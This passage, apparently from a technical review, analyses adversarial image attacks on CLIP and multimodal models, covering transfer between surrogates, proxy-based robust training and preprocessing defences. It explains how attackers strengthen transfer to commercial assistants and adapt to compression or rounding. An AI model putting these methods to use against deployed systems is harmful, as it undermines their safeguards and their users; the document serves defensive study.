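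FARE's success as a surrogate for CLIP may have the same cause as the earlier result that slightly robust ImageNet classifiers make better surrogates for CLIP than ordinary ones. But FARE also started from CLIP's weights, and this experiment can't separate the effect of those weights from the effect of robustness. The AdvXL models, which didn't start from OpenAI's weights, removed only 10% to 12%.

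These figures probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do, because each attack used only one surrogate, used no random crops, and optimised the loss of the whole multimodal model. None of these studies combined robust surrogates with an attack designed for transfer, such as M-Attack-V2.

An attacker may not need transfer, because Schlarmann and colleagues published their robust weights and anyone can run a white-box attack on a system that uses them unchanged. An operator also can't safely recover the clean accuracy lost with a robust encoder by adding an ordinary one. When Malik and colleagues combined AdvXL-G with CLIP in one model, the clean COCO score rose from 110.4 to 125.9, but the score under a white-box attack at 8/255 fell from 75.6 to 10.9.

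### Resistance between ordinary CLIP models

Ordinary CLIP models can also appear robust to adversarial images made on one another. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) made images on each of four OpenAI encoders (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and two ResNets), using ten steps of projected gradient descent at 1/255, and tested them on the other three. The ViT-B/32 lost no more than 20% accuracy on several of the eight datasets, and the ViTs resisted better than the ResNets. ALIGN, a different image-text model, lost at most four percentage points on each of seven datasets when shown images made on CLIP.

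Fu and colleagues use the term "proxy adversarial robustness" for what is in effect a low transfer rate, meaning that few adversarial images made on another model fool the target. Other studies report high transfer rates, but they used very different attacks, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

The perturbation budget is the most obvious difference. In the linear approximation, a perturbation that lowers the target's margin by 0.08 at 16/255 would lower it by only 0.005 at 1/255, much less than the cat-and-dog margin of 0.03.

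The attack was also weak for its budget. On average over 16 datasets, the ViT-B/32 kept 17% accuracy on images made with its own gradients, compared with 60% on clean images. AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, reduced its accuracy to less than 2% at the same budget. Many of the images that failed to transfer may therefore also have failed to fool the surrogate.

The perturbation budget alone doesn't explain the gap. Fu and colleagues also made adversarial images on the ViT-B/32 at 4/255 and 8/255, and the other encoders still kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy. The table compares the 8/255 result with those of two attacks from earlier sections, by Inkawhich and colleagues (second row) and Hu and colleagues (third row).

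| What the attack optimises | Surrogate and target | Budget | Steps | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores | OpenAI B/32 to other OpenAI encoders | 8/255 | 10 | At least 75% |
| Image embedding | OpenAI B/32 to OpenAI B/16 | 16/255 | 20 | 38% |
| Every patch in every layer | LAION B/16 to segmentation systems with a ViT-B | 8/255 | 250 | 17% |

The first two rows share a surrogate and a target, the B/16, but the second attack had twice the budget and twice the steps, and pushed the whole embedding away from its starting point. The third attack caused much more damage than the first with the same budget, although segmentation is a different task and some of the segmentation systems may have contained the surrogate's weights. Attacks on commercial models use stronger settings still. Zhao and colleagues used four surrogates, 300 steps and ten random crops per step, with a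 budget of 16/255.

Fu and colleagues suggest that CLIP training makes models differ more, because the image and text encoders learn together instead of fitting a fixed list of labels. As evidence, they show that adversarial images made on a ResNet-20, a small conventional classifier, cut the accuracy of six other conventional networks below 15%. They don't give the budget for that comparison, so it can't isolate the effect of CLIP training. In the earlier benchmark with a ResNet-152 surrogate, CLIP training reduced the damage to ResNets but made no visible difference to ViTs.

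### Using the resistance to train a defence

If images that fool one CLIP model usually leave another's answers intact, the second model can act as a teacher. Fu and colleagues used an ordinary ViT-B/16 (the proxy) to train a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The main training loss is

KL( p_target(x + δ) ‖ p_proxy(x + δ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The perturbation δ comes from an attack on the model being trained. The proxy, whose weights stay fixed, classifies the same perturbed image, and its probabilities are the training target.

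On its own, this loss damaged accuracy on clean images. The full method therefore starts with a slow warm-up that trains the target's outputs on altered images to match the proxy's outputs on the clean versions, and keeps a running average of the weights from this stage. The main stage uses a much higher learning rate, but at the start of each epoch it averages the current weights equally with those from the warm-up.

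The next table gives average percentage accuracy over 16 datasets. Both attacks were white-box, with a budget of 1/255. PMG is an earlier method that also uses the original CLIP as a guide.

| Method | Clean | Ten-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.9 | 17.4 | 1.7 |
| TeCoA | 47.0 | 27.0 | – |
| PMG | 55.2 | 30.0 | 5.6 |
| Proxy method | 57.8 | 35.2 | 11.4 |

The proxy method had the best accuracy under attack and lost only two points on clean images. But AutoAttack removed two thirds of the accuracy that remained under the simpler attack. When Fu and colleagues trained and tested at 8/255, the proxy method's accuracy under the ten-step attack was only 5.7%, compared with 1.4% for TeCoA.

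They also report an "adaptive" attack that uses the gradients of both the trained model and the proxy. It was weaker than the plain attack, leaving 42.5% accuracy instead of 35.2%. An attacker with both sets of gradients could ignore the proxy's, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well as the plain one. The 42.5% is therefore a sign that this attack was poorly designed, and isn't evidence of a strong defence.

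### Compression, rounding and denoising

Preprocessing tries to remove the perturbation from the image without changing the encoder. JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, represents each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave. It rounds the waves that represent fine texture the most, so it should remove fine patterns more easily than coarse ones. Diffusion purification adds noise to the image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it.

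Reducing the bit depth rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. With 16 levels, these are 17 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255. At a budget of 16/255, M-Attack-V2 changes each value by nearly 10 steps on average, according to figures from Zhao and colleagues. If the attack raises a value from 116 to 126, both round to 119 and the change disappears. If it raises a value from 120 to 130, the values round to 119 and 136, so the change grows from 10 steps to 17.

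When starting values are spread evenly, a change of 10 crosses a rounding boundary in 10 of 17 cases, and the average change after rounding is still 10. Rounding therefore adds noise to the perturbation but does not shrink it on average. Random noise of up to 16/255 hardly affected CLIP's accuracy in tests by Inkawhich and colleagues, so a perturbation that works through many pixels together may well survive rounding.

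Liu and colleagues tested six defended image classifiers. Two were adversarially trained, and the others used JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, diffusion purification or a neural network trained to remove adversarial noise. They ran a targeted attack with a budget of 8/255, using up to 64 ordinary ImageNet classifiers as surrogates.

Attack success rose with the number of surrogates on all six. Liu and colleagues report gains, presumably in percentage points, of more than 20 against adversarial training, more than 30 against diffusion purification and more than 70 against the denoising network. They say that a larger ensemble can "break" such defences. The gain against purification shows that it protects less well against a large ensemble than a test with one surrogate would suggest, though most attacks may still fail.

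These classifiers weren't CLIP models, so the gains may differ in size for CLIP. Commercial assistants provide indirect evidence about preprocessing, since transferred images often work on them despite whatever resizing or compression the services apply.

### Attackers who expect the defence

Liu and colleagues made their images without taking the defences into account. This makes their successful attacks more convincing, because an attacker who knew about the defence could have done at least as well. Blocking these images is a much easier test for a defence than facing an attacker who knows about it and may be able to adapt.

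An attacker can adapt to preprocessing without access to the target model by adding the same processing to the random transformations that many transfer attacks already apply before each gradient calculation. If the processing includes rounding, which has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, the attacker can compute gradients as if rounding left the values unchanged. Even if the attacker doesn't adapt, the random transformations should give such attacks some resistance to preprocessing.

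Malik and colleagues tested random noise as a defence for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. Adding noise to adversarial images raised the average cosine similarity between their features and those of the clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. Performance recovered from near zero to roughly the level of robust encoders, with little loss on clean images. Much of this gain remained when the attacker averaged the loss over noisy copies of the image.

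They caution, however, that noise doesn't protect against a white-box attacker who adapts fully to the defence, and recommend it only against attackers with less knowledge. They didn't test it on images made with several surrogates and random crops, so we don't know how well it works against the best transfer attacks.

White-box tests are more informative for robust encoders, because a white-box attacker could always submit the transferred image. Accuracy under the best possible white-box attack is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under any transfer attack with the same budget. Real attacks only estimate this bound, and weak ones overestimate it, as the drop from 35% to 11% under AutoAttack shows. For FARE, the estimated bound at 4/255 is 32% accuracy on the 13 datasets. None of these studies reports an estimate for zero-shot classification at 16/255, the budget of most attacks on commercial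 models.
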